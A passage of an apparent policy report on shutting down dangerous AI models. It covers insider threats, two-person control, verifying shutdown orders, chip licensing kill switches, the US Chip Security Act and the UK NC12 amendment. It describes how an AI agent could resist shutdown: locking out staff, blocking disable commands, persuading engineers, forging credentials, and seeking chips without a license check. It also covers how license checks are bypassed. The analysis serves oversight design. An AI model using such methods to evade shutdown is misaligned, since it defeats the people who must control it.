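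Size thresholds are a harder problem. Regulators set them high to avoid burdening ordinary businesses, and a threshold of 75 megawatts covers the campuses that train frontier models. But an agent like the one in the Brown scenario could run on a few racks in a building with hundreds of other tenants. A threshold low enough to catch those racks would also cover factories, hospitals and universities, and the utility could not tell from their electricity use whether they were running a dangerous model.

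## Insider threat and false orders

Someone with legitimate access has to carry out an order to stop a model, whether at an engineer's desk, in a data hall or in a utility's control room. The same access would let that person stop a model that should keep running, or protect one that should be shut down. Security specialists call this an insider threat. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes a definition that covers harm an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", so it includes honest mistakes and harm done by people whom an outsider has fooled.

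### Four ways an insider can fail

| Kind of failure | Who intends harm | Possible effect on a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | The insider | Stops a model wrongly, or disables the means of stopping it |
| Theft of weights or hardware | The insider | Leaves a copy running where staff can't reach it |
| Coercion or deception | An outsider who threatens or misleads the insider | Produces a wrongful stop, or cancels a needed one |
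| Honest error | Nobody | Stops the wrong machines, or misses the right ones |

Sabotage and theft call for different safeguards than mistakes and deception do. Background checks may keep out a saboteur or a thief, but they do little to stop an honest technician from opening the wrong breaker or believing a convincing caller.

In a 2007 sabotage case, a contract computer worker at California's grid operator broke the glass over an emergency power-off button and shut down much of the operator's data center in Folsom. Homes kept their electricity, but computers that the operator used to communicate with the power market crashed. The worker pleaded guilty in federal court to attempting to damage an energy facility. In 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that the intern had tampered with code to disrupt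 the training of AI models.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking confidential documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned the engineer's badge at a US office while the engineer was in China, so the entry records falsely showed the engineer at the office.

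An OpenAI engineer is awaiting trial on a related charge, with the trial set for January 20 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). OpenAI staff found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room on September 30, about two days after someone had plugged it into the back of a television, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Camera footage showed the engineer near the room on several dates. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device in company conference*).

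In July 2020, callers posing as Twitter's IT department talked several employees into giving up their logins, then took over the accounts of politicians and celebrities, according to an investigation by New York's financial regulator. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Such a case could involve carelessness, deception or complicity, and a company may have to respond before it knows which.

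Honest error gets less attention than spying, but speakers at a security industry panel named it as the main risk factor, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Data Center Hyper Growth Is Outpacing Security Execution, ISC West Panel Says* (2026). In February 2017 an AWS employee who meant to take a few servers out of service mistyped a command and removed many more, which left AWS's main storage service in its Virginia region down or impaired for about four hours. AWS says it then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse commands that would take a system below its minimum capacity. These limits protect against a wrongful shutdown, but they would also obstruct an engineer who needed to switch off everything at once.

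### RAND's security levels

AI companies now refer to the security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which is based on interviews with about thirty experts. The levels describe what a company needs to resist increasingly capable attackers, from amateurs at Security Level 1 (SL1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. Defense against insiders begins at SL3, which also covers criminal groups and industrial spies.

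RAND's experts also estimated how likely various attacks were to succeed against an ordinary technology company with basic security. For both bribery and extortion, they gave the most capable criminal groups and industrial spies a 60% to 80% chance, and the top state operations more than 80%. These are rough averages of opinion, and an attack counted as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights. RAND also lists armed break-ins as a threat, and its examples include a 2007 raid on a colocation site in Chicago, where robbers attacked the night manager and took about twenty servers.

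| Level | Physical access | Vetting | Control by more than one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | At least two locked doors or guarded checkpoints on every route to the machines | Background checks for all employees, and screening every six months for those with access to weights | Two people approve changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Guards and electronic systems on every route at all times | A reliability program like the one for US nuclear weapons staff | No lone person or pair can enter without further approval |
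| SL5 | Several armed guards at all times | As SL4, plus personal protection for people whom outsiders might threaten | Nobody works on the system alone |

RAND considered only the theft of weights, so its security levels don't specify who may stop a model. Some of the measures could slow a shutdown. At SL4, for instance, changes to the code that controls access to the weights wait about 24 hours so that colleagues can block a malicious one. A company that applied the same rule to its shutdown software could be unable to fix a faulty stop command during an emergency. SL5 might make a shutdown easier, because it puts security well ahead of keeping the system available, and staff used to that priority may be more willing to accept an outage.

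### What later standards require

Anthropic's 2025 report on ASL-3, one of its own safety standards, listed two-party authorization among the protections for model weights. The standard did not then cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. According to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's February 2026 policy recommends that the industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of frontier companies at roughly SL3. A chief executive is also a hard case for a shutdown, because staff normally assume that an order from the top is legitimate.

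*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft published in March, has the most detailed rules for staff. It divides jobs into five sensitivity levels. Under the draft, every employee fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, and the company interviews both the candidates for the top two levels and their references. Staff are rescreened every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

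Only people at the highest level may enter without an escort a "Red Zone", the hardened area that holds the protected systems. Everyone else, including vendors, needs continuous supervision there, so an outside electrician who came to open a breaker would need an escort. At least two authorized people must be in the zone at all times. At an ordinary data center with three people on the night shift, that would leave one person for the rest of the building.

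Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough to keep out the best-resourced spies, and suggest that governments may have to help. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also call for vetting suited to sensitive AI work, although the experts they consulted did not rate it among the ten most important areas.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's approach to cover research ideas, which an insider can pass on in a short conversation. Its main remedy is compartmentalization, in which each person learns only what the job requires. This could hinder an emergency shutdown if the technician at the breaker doesn't know which racks run the model.

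US government guidelines are less advanced. NIST (2026) included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and the SL5 draft in the program of a July workshop. NIST's own draft on AI data centers lists insider threats but leaves personnel, buildings, power and cooling to a related project, according to the law firm summary *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Staff with physical access remain a concern even where chips encrypt data, because researchers have broken some of these protections with physical attacks, and makers of commercial chips generally don't promise that their chips will resist them.

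### The arithmetic of two-person control

Two-person control requires two authorized people to approve an action. It makes sabotage and honest mistakes much less likely, but the second person may be absent, slow or unconvinced. In the text that Thiergart and colleagues build on, NIST tells organizations to consider this risk where public safety depends on an immediate response.

Suppose three people on a shift can stop a model. Each has a 0.1 probability of failing to act in a real emergency and a 0.001 probability of stopping the model in a false alarm. Assume for now that they decide independently.

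If any one of them can stop the model, a needed stop fails only when all three fail:

missed stop: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

wrongful stop: 1 − 0.999³ ≈ 0.003

If two of the three have to act, a needed stop fails when at least two fail:

missed stop: (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) + 0.1³ = 0.028

wrongful stop: (3 × 0.001² × 0.999) + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

| Rule | Missed stop, per emergency | Wrongful stop, per false alarm |
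|---|---|---|
| One person holds the only switch | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Any one of three | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.000003 |
| All three | 0.271 | 0.000000001 |

Requiring two of three switch-holders to agree leads to fewer missed stops and fewer wrongful stops than relying on a single switch-holder. Choosing between "two of three" and "any one" is harder, because letting more people act alone makes both needed and wrongful stops more likely. "Any one" prevents 27 more missed stops per 1,000 emergencies but causes about three more wrongful stops per 1,000 false alarms. If a site has 100 false alarms for every real emergency, "any one" is the better rule only when a missed stop does more than about 11 times as much harm as a wrongful one. That would probably be true for an agent that is breaking into hospitals, but it would not be true for a coding agent that has hidden a shortcut.

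Independence is the weak assumption. A forged order can mislead everyone at once, because all three people hear the same story. Suppose that one false alarm in 100 is a forged call, and that half of these calls convince the whole shift. Under "two of three", the probability of a wrongful stop becomes:

(0.01 × 0.5) + 0.000003 ≈ 0.005

That is about 1,700 times the earlier figure. Under "any one" it rises from 0.003 to about 0.008, so the second approval loses nearly all of its advantage. A shared cause can also prevent a needed stop. If a dead phone line or a false reassurance keeps all three people from acting in one emergency out of 20, even "any one" misses about 5% of emergencies instead of 0.1%.

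Real groups fall between these extremes. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false warning of a missile attack to phones across the state. According to the US communications regulator, the employee had heard a drill message that included the words "this is not a drill" and believed the attack was real. Colleagues who heard the same message knew it was an exercise. A rule requiring a second person's approval would probably have prevented the alert, and the state adopted one afterward. The correction took 38 minutes, partly because nobody had prepared a way to send it.

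A site can set different rules for different actions. One person could have permission to pause a job or disconnect a single rack, which does limited damage and is easy to reverse. Cutting power to a hall or restarting a model that someone has stopped could require two people. The site would also need to decide in advance what happens when the second person doesn't answer, since otherwise an attacker could block a shutdown by keeping one phone busy.

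### Checking that an order is real

A second approver adds the most protection by checking the order through a different channel, because two technicians who listen to the same call are judging the same evidence.

Urgent official orders are tempting to forge. Bloomberg reported that in 2021 Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers who posed as police and sent fake emergency requests. Police can make such requests without a court order because lives may be at risk, and companies feel pressure to answer quickly. An emergency order to stop a model would create the same pressure.

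A familiar voice or face is no longer good evidence that an order is genuine. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video meeting with AI-generated imitations of senior colleagues.

A workable check at a data center might go like this:

1. The order gives the site, the racks or breakers, the kind of stop, an expiry time and a number that nobody has used before.
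2. The technician ends the call and phones the issuing office on a number from a printed list.
3. A second person confirms the order with someone else, such as the owner of the servers.
4. Both people record what they confirmed before anyone touches a switch.

The one-time number keeps an attacker from reusing a recording of a genuine order. Naming the racks limits the damage if the order is false. The calls might take five minutes, which would have fitted easily into the 90 minutes Anthropic had to obey the government's order in June 2026. But five minutes is a long delay when an agent is already stealing credentials.

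A digital signature is quicker to check, but it is reliable only if the signing key is safe. OpenAI's agents used a stolen key to forge administrator credentials in July 2026, so a company should keep the key for shutdown orders on a separate device that its AI agents can't reach. Staff also need a way to check orders when the network is down. US nuclear missile crews check launch orders against sealed codes in a locked safe, and a data center could do the same for shutdown orders.

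Cancellations need as much checking as shutdown orders. Someone who wanted to keep a dangerous model running could call ten minutes after a genuine order and say it had been a drill. An attacker might also send a series of false orders until tired staff stopped taking them seriously.

Checks of this kind cannot establish that an order is wise or lawful. A corrupt executive's order would pass every step if the executive had the authority to issue it, which is one reason to get the second confirmation from a different company.

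### Persuasion by an AI system

An AI system could try to persuade staff to withhold a needed shutdown or carry out a wrongful one. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that a misaligned model inside a government agency can pose much the same risk as a disloyal employee, and that existing insider-threat programs haven't adapted. Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned models as an insider threat, but leave specific measures against them to later versions of their standard.

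Good evidence shows that language models can change people's minds in conversation. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or the model. When the model had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two differed. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, but the participants were giving opinions on social and political questions. A technician with a confirmed order and a written procedure is less open to persuasion, and may never talk to the model.

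The developer's on-call engineers are more exposed to persuasion by the model, because they read its reasoning and may use AI assistants to investigate an alarm. So at least one of the people deciding on a stop should work from evidence the model didn't write, such as network logs, and should have the authority to proceed with the stop even if the model's explanation has convinced a colleague that it isn't needed.

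### The kill switch as a target

Any reliable way to stop a model would also be useful to someone who wanted to cause an outage. At least one insider has already done something similar on a small scale. In 2025, a US court sentenced a software developer to four years in prison for planting code in an employer's network. Part of the code, which prosecutors called a "kill switch", locked out thousands of users when the company disabled the developer's account.

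A group of lawyers and technologists object to the AI Kill Switch Act in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). They argue that a mandated switch wouldn't solve the problem its supporters fear and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They would prefer rules on testing, secure design and resilience. Speaking about data centers in general, former White House cyber official Anthony Ferrante similarly warns in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* that attackers who compromised one neglected part of a site could "essentially shut down all those computers."

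Attackers already have a target, because cloud operators can switch off thousands of servers through management controllers, some of which have serious firmware flaws. A legal duty to protect and test shutdown systems might make them safer. But it could also increase the risk if it led many companies to buy the same product, because a single flaw would then expose all of them.

Supporters can also point out that each company would build its own means of stopping its models, and the Department of Homeland Security would order shutdowns but couldn't carry them out itself. An attacker would have to break into each company separately or forge an order from the department. Forging an order looks easier, since a company would have to obey before asking for reconsideration. The bill would be safer if it required the department to set up a way for companies to confirm an order within minutes.

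The critics open with a scenario in which an AI system has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A switch that depended on those passwords would fail, but a technician could still open a breaker. The critics' objection is strongest against a single remote switch that can stop many sites. It is much weaker against switches that work only on site, cover one zone each and need two people to operate, because an attacker would have to fool or recruit staff at every building.

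## Kill switches in chips

Some researchers want to put an off switch inside the AI chip, so that the chip stops unless someone outside the data center lets it run. A government or chipmaker could then stop the chips even if nobody at the data center cooperated.

Most of these designs began as ways to enforce export controls. A feature that makes a smuggled chip useless to the smuggler could also stop a chip that is running a dangerous model.

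### Three designs

With a *remote disable command*, the chip works normally until it receives a signed order to stop. Some farm machines already have a similar feature. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken nearly $5 million worth of equipment from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and found that someone had locked the machines remotely. A chip could shut down within seconds of receiving such an order, but anyone who cut its outside connection could block the order.

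A chip with a *renewable license* needs new permission at regular intervals and stops when that permission runs out, without anyone having to send it a signal.

A *rule-enforcing module* is a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip and permits only approved uses. Scher and Thiergart describe a version called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Its processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the work the owner declared, and control which other chips the AI chip can exchange data with. A protective enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

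Such a module could in principle stop one model without interrupting other work on the same chips, which the simpler designs can't do. But it can only enforce rules that a processor can check, such as "run only these approved weights", so it couldn't enforce a rule like "don't attack hospitals".

### How a license stops a chip

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) sets out a simple version called offline licensing. The chip doesn't have to stay online, because someone can bring it a license as a file. A full cycle would go roughly like this:

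1. *Identity:* The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the license issuer records who owns the chip.
2. *Start-up:* The chip checks that its firmware is genuine. Otherwise the owner could install a version that ignored licenses.
3. *License:* The issuer signs a message that says how much work the chip may do. The chip checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them.
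4. *Counting:* The chip keeps a running count of its work, for example in clock cycles.
5. *Expiry:* When the count passes the allowance, the chip halts.
6. *Renewal:* The operator gets a new license, and the chip resumes.

An owner might try to reuse an old license. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes preventing this with a nonce, a random number that the chip generates for each request. The new license has to match that number, so an old one won't work.

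A counter and a clock limit the chip in different ways. A counter stops when the chip is off, so an operator can save up unused work. Take the 770 racks from the earlier 100-megawatt example, and suppose every chip has just received an allowance for 24 hours of work. The issuer then refuses all renewals, but the operator wants to keep a 20-rack model running. The operator could switch off the other racks at once and use them 20 at a time:

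770 racks ÷ 20 racks ≈ 38 groups

38 groups × 24 hours = 38 days

A license with a fixed end time would stop all 770 racks within a day. The chip needs a secure clock for this to work, one that keeps time without outside power and that the owner can't set back. *Near-Term Enforcement* suggests comparing several clocks inside the chip for disagreements as a partial protection.

### How long a chip keeps running

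Suppose that each license lasts T hours by the clock and each chip renews only when its license runs out. If the issuer stops all renewals, a chip that renewed a moment earlier can run for another T hours, while one that was about to renew stops almost immediately. If the expiry times are spread evenly:

longest remaining run = T

average remaining run = T ÷ 2

share of chips still running after t hours = 1 − (t ÷ T)

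With 24-hour licenses, the average chip runs for another 12 hours, and a quarter of the chips are still running after 18.

The average is a poor guide to when the model stops. The 770 racks hold 55,440 GPUs, and one copy of a large model needs about ten. An operator who kept regrouping the working chips could run a copy for almost all of the 24 hours. Without regrouping, a copy would stop when the first of its ten licenses expired, after about 2.2 hours on average (24 ÷ 11). A training run on 20,000 chips would lose its first chip in about four seconds and would stall unless the operator had spares ready.

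Shorter licenses stop a model sooner but make everyone more dependent on the issuer. The last column shows how many chips would stop if the issuer's systems failed for three hours.

| License length | Longest run after renewals end | Average run | Chips stopped by a three-hour issuer outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | All |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 12.5% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | 1.8% |
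| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 0.4% |

If chips renewed their 24-hour licenses halfway through, they would always have at least 12 hours left and could keep running through any shorter outage. But if renewals were deliberately stopped, the average chip would run for another 18 hours, compared with 12 if chips renewed only at expiry.

Licensing is therefore not an especially fast way to stop a model. Four technicians could disconnect the 770 racks by hand in a little over three hours, and a remote power-off script might take five minutes. The advantage of licensing is that it works without help from anyone in the building. The issuer would still have to know which chips to refuse, and its records would list chips and their owners but not the models running on them.

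### Fail-open and fail-closed

A control "fails open" if the thing it controls keeps working when the control breaks, and "fails closed" if that thing stops working. An electric lock on a fire exit should fail open so that people can get out, whereas a lock on a vault should fail closed. Electricians use "open" differently, since opening a breaker cuts the power.

A chip with a remote disable switch keeps running unless it receives a command to stop, while a licensed chip normally stops unless its license is renewed. This difference matters if an AI agent has taken over a data center's network. The agent could block all outside messages to protect itself from a disable command, but with licensed chips it would also block the renewals it needs to keep running.

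The drawback of expiring licenses is that an ordinary fault can also stop legitimate work. On August 12, 2008, VMware customers' licenses expired because the company had mistakenly left a date check in an update. VMware's software divides a server into virtual machines, and the affected servers could no longer start them, although machines that were already running continued. Some administrators got around the problem by setting their servers' clocks back, which a secure clock has to prevent.

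*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an intermediate design in which a chip with an expired license runs at reduced capacity instead of shutting down. This would disrupt a hospital's chatbot less, but a hacking agent may still be dangerous when slowed down. A grace period would add to T.

*Embedded Off-Switches* suggests that several issuers could also share control. Suppose three issuers are each unavailable 1% of the time, independently. If a license needs all three signatures, renewal fails about 3% of the time. If any two are enough, it fails about 0.03% of the time. But the "any two" rule also makes a chip harder to stop, because two issuers have to refuse instead of one.

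### From operating licenses to security blocks

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would need an "operating license" to run. According to Axios, CNAS acknowledged that versions of the technology existed but would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. It also suggested that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge chip had the feature. A scheme that covered only Nvidia chips would be incomplete, since Anthropic also runs Claude on chips from Amazon and Google.

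The firmware design followed in April 2024. It would only switch a chip on or off. Its main attraction was speed, because it was meant to be something companies could deploy within a year, ideally as an update to chips they had already sold. Its weakness is that it depends on security hardware already in the chip, which was not designed to resist an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time.

In September 2025 *Embedded Off-Switches*, a follow-up to the firmware proposal, proposed moving the license check into the circuits of future chips. Each chip would contain thousands of independent "security blocks", each of which would stop essential operations if it didn't find a current license. An attacker would have to defeat blocks all over the chip instead of a single check. The design can't be applied to existing chips.

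Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) might provide a kill switch in chips. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They warned that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research first.

Companies have built several of the parts, mostly for other purposes.

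| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Secret key in each chip and signed firmware | In current Nvidia data center GPUs |
| License that unlocks features of a processor | Sold by Intel for some server processors |
| Software that estimates a GPU's location | In use on more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs |
| Firmware license that halts an AI chip | Published design |
| Thousands of security blocks in each chip | Published design |
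| Rule-enforcing module in a tamper-detecting enclosure | Published design |

None of the last three appears to have reached a commercial AI chip. The published designs include little detail about how a large cluster would behave when thousands of licenses expired at different times.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require checks on the location of exported AI chips, but not a way to shut them down. As of December 4, 2026, it was not yet law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed the day before to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. He had not signaled support for the measures before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense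 Bill* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's chances look good, but leaders had not yet released the final text.

Earlier versions differ in how close they come to requiring a kill switch. The Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would give the Department of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Commerce would also have to study further mechanisms, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and require any it judged appropriate. This could have led to a shutdown function a few years later.

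Bill Huizenga, the Republican who sponsored the House bill, drafted a narrower version that August. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) drops the study of changing how chips function. It also states that nothing in it requires Commerce to demand mechanisms that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", though that wording doesn't forbid Commerce from demanding them.

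The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs to be confident that they won't end up with the Chinese military. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) says that the committee's version could rely on location trackers, on-site audits or legal attestations. An exporter might therefore comply without changing the chip.

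The budget office expected the work to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees. Ten people can fill about two posts around the clock. That may be enough to review reports about smuggled chips, but a government office that renewed licenses for every AI chip every day would need far more staff and much more reliable computers.

The strictest option is a ping, a message that the chip has to answer. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds:

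10 milliseconds ÷ 2 × 200 kilometers = 1,000 kilometers

The chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server that sent the ping. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer. Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's secret key as the main weakness, because a thief who extracted it could answer from another machine at the approved address.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI chips would have to run its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses server readings and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

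Knowing where chips are would help officials trace a model running abroad. The act would not help them do this for a model running on OpenAI's racks in Abilene, because it covers only chips that leave the United States or change hands in another country.

### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia argued against kill switches in August 2025, shortly after Chinese regulators had summoned it over suspected back doors, or hidden ways into a system, in a chip it sold in China. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and argued that such features would give hackers a way in and create other vulnerabilities. It cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip from 1993 that gave officials a way to decrypt calls. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed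 that users could defeat the government's access and still use the encryption.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* extends the argument to location checks, warning that a weakness in them could spread to allied countries that rely on American chips. Foreign customers might also hesitate to buy a chip that Washington can switch off. China already objects to milder measures, such as the plan to put the three export bills into the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

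Supporters can answer that a license is not a secret back door, because buyers would know about it and outside experts could test a published design. This addresses the secrecy but not the danger of having one control over so many chips. The Clipper chip's purpose was also public, and it still had a serious flaw.

Nvidia's objection is strong against chips that accept remote disable commands and weaker against chips that stop when nobody renews their license. A thief who stole the key that signs disable commands could shut down every chip that accepts them. A thief who stole a license-signing key could only keep chips running, which would defeat the switch without causing an outage. To cause an outage, an attacker would have to take the license issuer offline and keep it offline, and long licenses or several issuers would make this harder. The larger risk with licenses is an accidental failure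 like VMware's.

Nvidia's GPUs accept firmware signed with Nvidia's key, so someone who stole that key could probably write an update that disabled them. Customers already trust Nvidia to protect the key, and a new kill switch would add to this existing risk.

The industry has also questioned whether location checks are possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Its Fleet Intelligence announcement of November 30 supports Foster's claim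 that tracking is feasible, but tracking a chip is much easier than building a license check that its owner can't remove.

### What changes for operations staff

With licensed chips, the decision to stop a model moves from the data center's staff to whoever holds the signing key. Technicians could no longer prevent a stop by refusing to carry it out, and they couldn't restart the chips after a mistaken one. An attacker who wanted to keep a model running would also gain less from a fake phone call to the night shift, because nobody on site could issue a license.

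Staff could still stop the chips by cutting their power. The breakers and power cables would work as before, and unplugging 20 racks would be much faster than waiting for a 24-hour license to expire.

Data center staff would have the physical access that tampering requires. An attacker would normally need the chip in hand to extract its secret key, disable its clock or get past its enclosure, and the technicians who replace failed parts handle chips every day. An owner determined to keep a model running could order them to help, so background checks on employees would be little protection. Outside inspectors would have to check the seals or count the chips.

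Routine repairs would require more care. A chip that was refused a license might look much like a broken one, and a technician who replaced it with a licensed spare could unknowingly restart the model. The repair ticket would have to show why the chip had stopped. Enclosures that destroy the chip could also make mistakes expensive, because technicians sometimes need to remove the metal plates and hoses attached to liquid-cooled chips.

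The chips that run frontier models today can't be shut off this way unless a firmware update can add the license check. Cloud operators would have to install that update on their own servers, and a smuggler or a hostile government would refuse it. If chipmakers put the check only into new chips, old ones could keep working without a license for years. An AI agent looking for somewhere to run would have good reason to choose them.

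## Kill switches in facilities

Chips without a license check will stay in use for years, and a switch in the building would work on them as well as on new ones. Every data center already has breakers. What most sites lack is a prepared way to use them because of what a model is doing. A facility kill switch therefore needs five parts:

- *Equipment* that cuts power or network connections to a known set of machines
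- *An order channel* through which someone with authority can reach the site at any hour
- *Trained people* on every shift who can carry out the order
- *Drills* that show how long the job takes
- *A restart rule* that settles who may turn the machines back on, and when

An emergency power-off (EPO) button provides only the equipment for a kill switch. People don't need an order to press an EPO button because they can see or smell the danger. The room can restart once electricians find it safe. A kill switch, by contrast, has to work when everyone in the room thinks the machines are fine.

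In the earlier 100-megawatt example, four technicians needed ten minutes to open forty breakers. If they also needed five minutes to confirm the order, five to find the breakers on a printed list and five to reach them, the shutdown would take 25 minutes. Motor-driven breakers that one person can open from a panel would save most of the ten minutes spent opening them. The other fifteen minutes depend on people and records, so drills matter as much as equipment.

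### New Clause 12

In 2026 British MPs debated a proposal that would have required most of these parts. Labour MP Alex Sobel wanted to add New Clause 12 (NC12) to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends the UK's cyber security rules to data centers. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) lists eleven other sponsors, including Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent. The campaign group ControlAI worked with Sobel on the proposal, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

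Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the text, which works as follows.

| Subsection | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | Regulations may let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system that it runs, in an AI emergency |
| 2 | Defines an AI emergency |
| 3 | The Secretary of State reports to Parliament within seven days and tries to arrange a debate in each House |
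| 4 | The regulations must cover shutdown equipment, secure communications, regular exercises and a review before restart |
| 5–6 | Failure to meet those requirements is a crime, and officials may gain powers to close the premises or turn systems off |
| 7–8 | The operator can apply to the High Court, which can confirm, change or cancel the requirements or order compensation |
| 9–12 | The government issues guidance to planning and other authorities, and reports every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies |

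An emergency would exist only if the Secretary of State had reasonable grounds to believe that the security or operation of an important computer system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk". This term means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

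The clause requires an existing compromise, even if the catastrophe is still in the future. Two weeks before the debate, Sobel had described it as covering both AI-driven cyberattacks and the development of superintelligent AI in UK data centers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). But a minister could not have used the power against a training run that hadn't compromised anything, and the text mentions superintelligence only as a subject for the six-monthly reports.

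The definition would also have missed the hacking agent in the Brown University scenario, which one firm runs for its own purposes on a leased rack. NC12 covers AI systems available to "a substantial number of individuals" in the UK, or to companies that provide essential services. The agent would probably have been available to neither group, even if it attacked many hospitals.

In other respects NC12 would have covered that building better than the two US bills. It puts its duties on whoever operates the data center, so a colocation landlord would need the equipment and could receive the order. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the landlord no duties.

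Subsection 5 makes it a crime to break the rules on preparation but doesn't mention disobeying a shutdown order. The officials' power to turn systems off depends on that same crime. If these provisions are read literally, an operator with fully compliant equipment and a complete record of drills could refuse a shutdown order without allowing officials to turn the systems off, unless the regulations also required operators to obey such orders.

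The right to go to court has a similar flaw. Sobel told MPs that any operator who received an order could apply for relief immediately. But in the text, the right arises when officials use their enforcement powers, and written notice of it may come after they have acted. An operator who simply obeyed the order would have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

NC12 also does not define "shutdown", so an operator could not tell from the text whether to pause the model, cut the power or do both. It sets no response time, minimum number of staff or end date for an order. Regulations could supply all of these, but under subsection 1 ministers only "may" make them, so passing the clause would not have guaranteed a working kill switch.

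### From the Commons to the Lords

MPs debated NC12 on June 16, 2026. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, Sobel argued that a minister responsible for national security should decide whether to shut down a data center. He expected the cost to be minimal because only a handful of sites would need new equipment and some already had it, but he gave no figure. Melanie Ward and Luke Myer, also Labour MPs, supported giving ministers last-resort powers.

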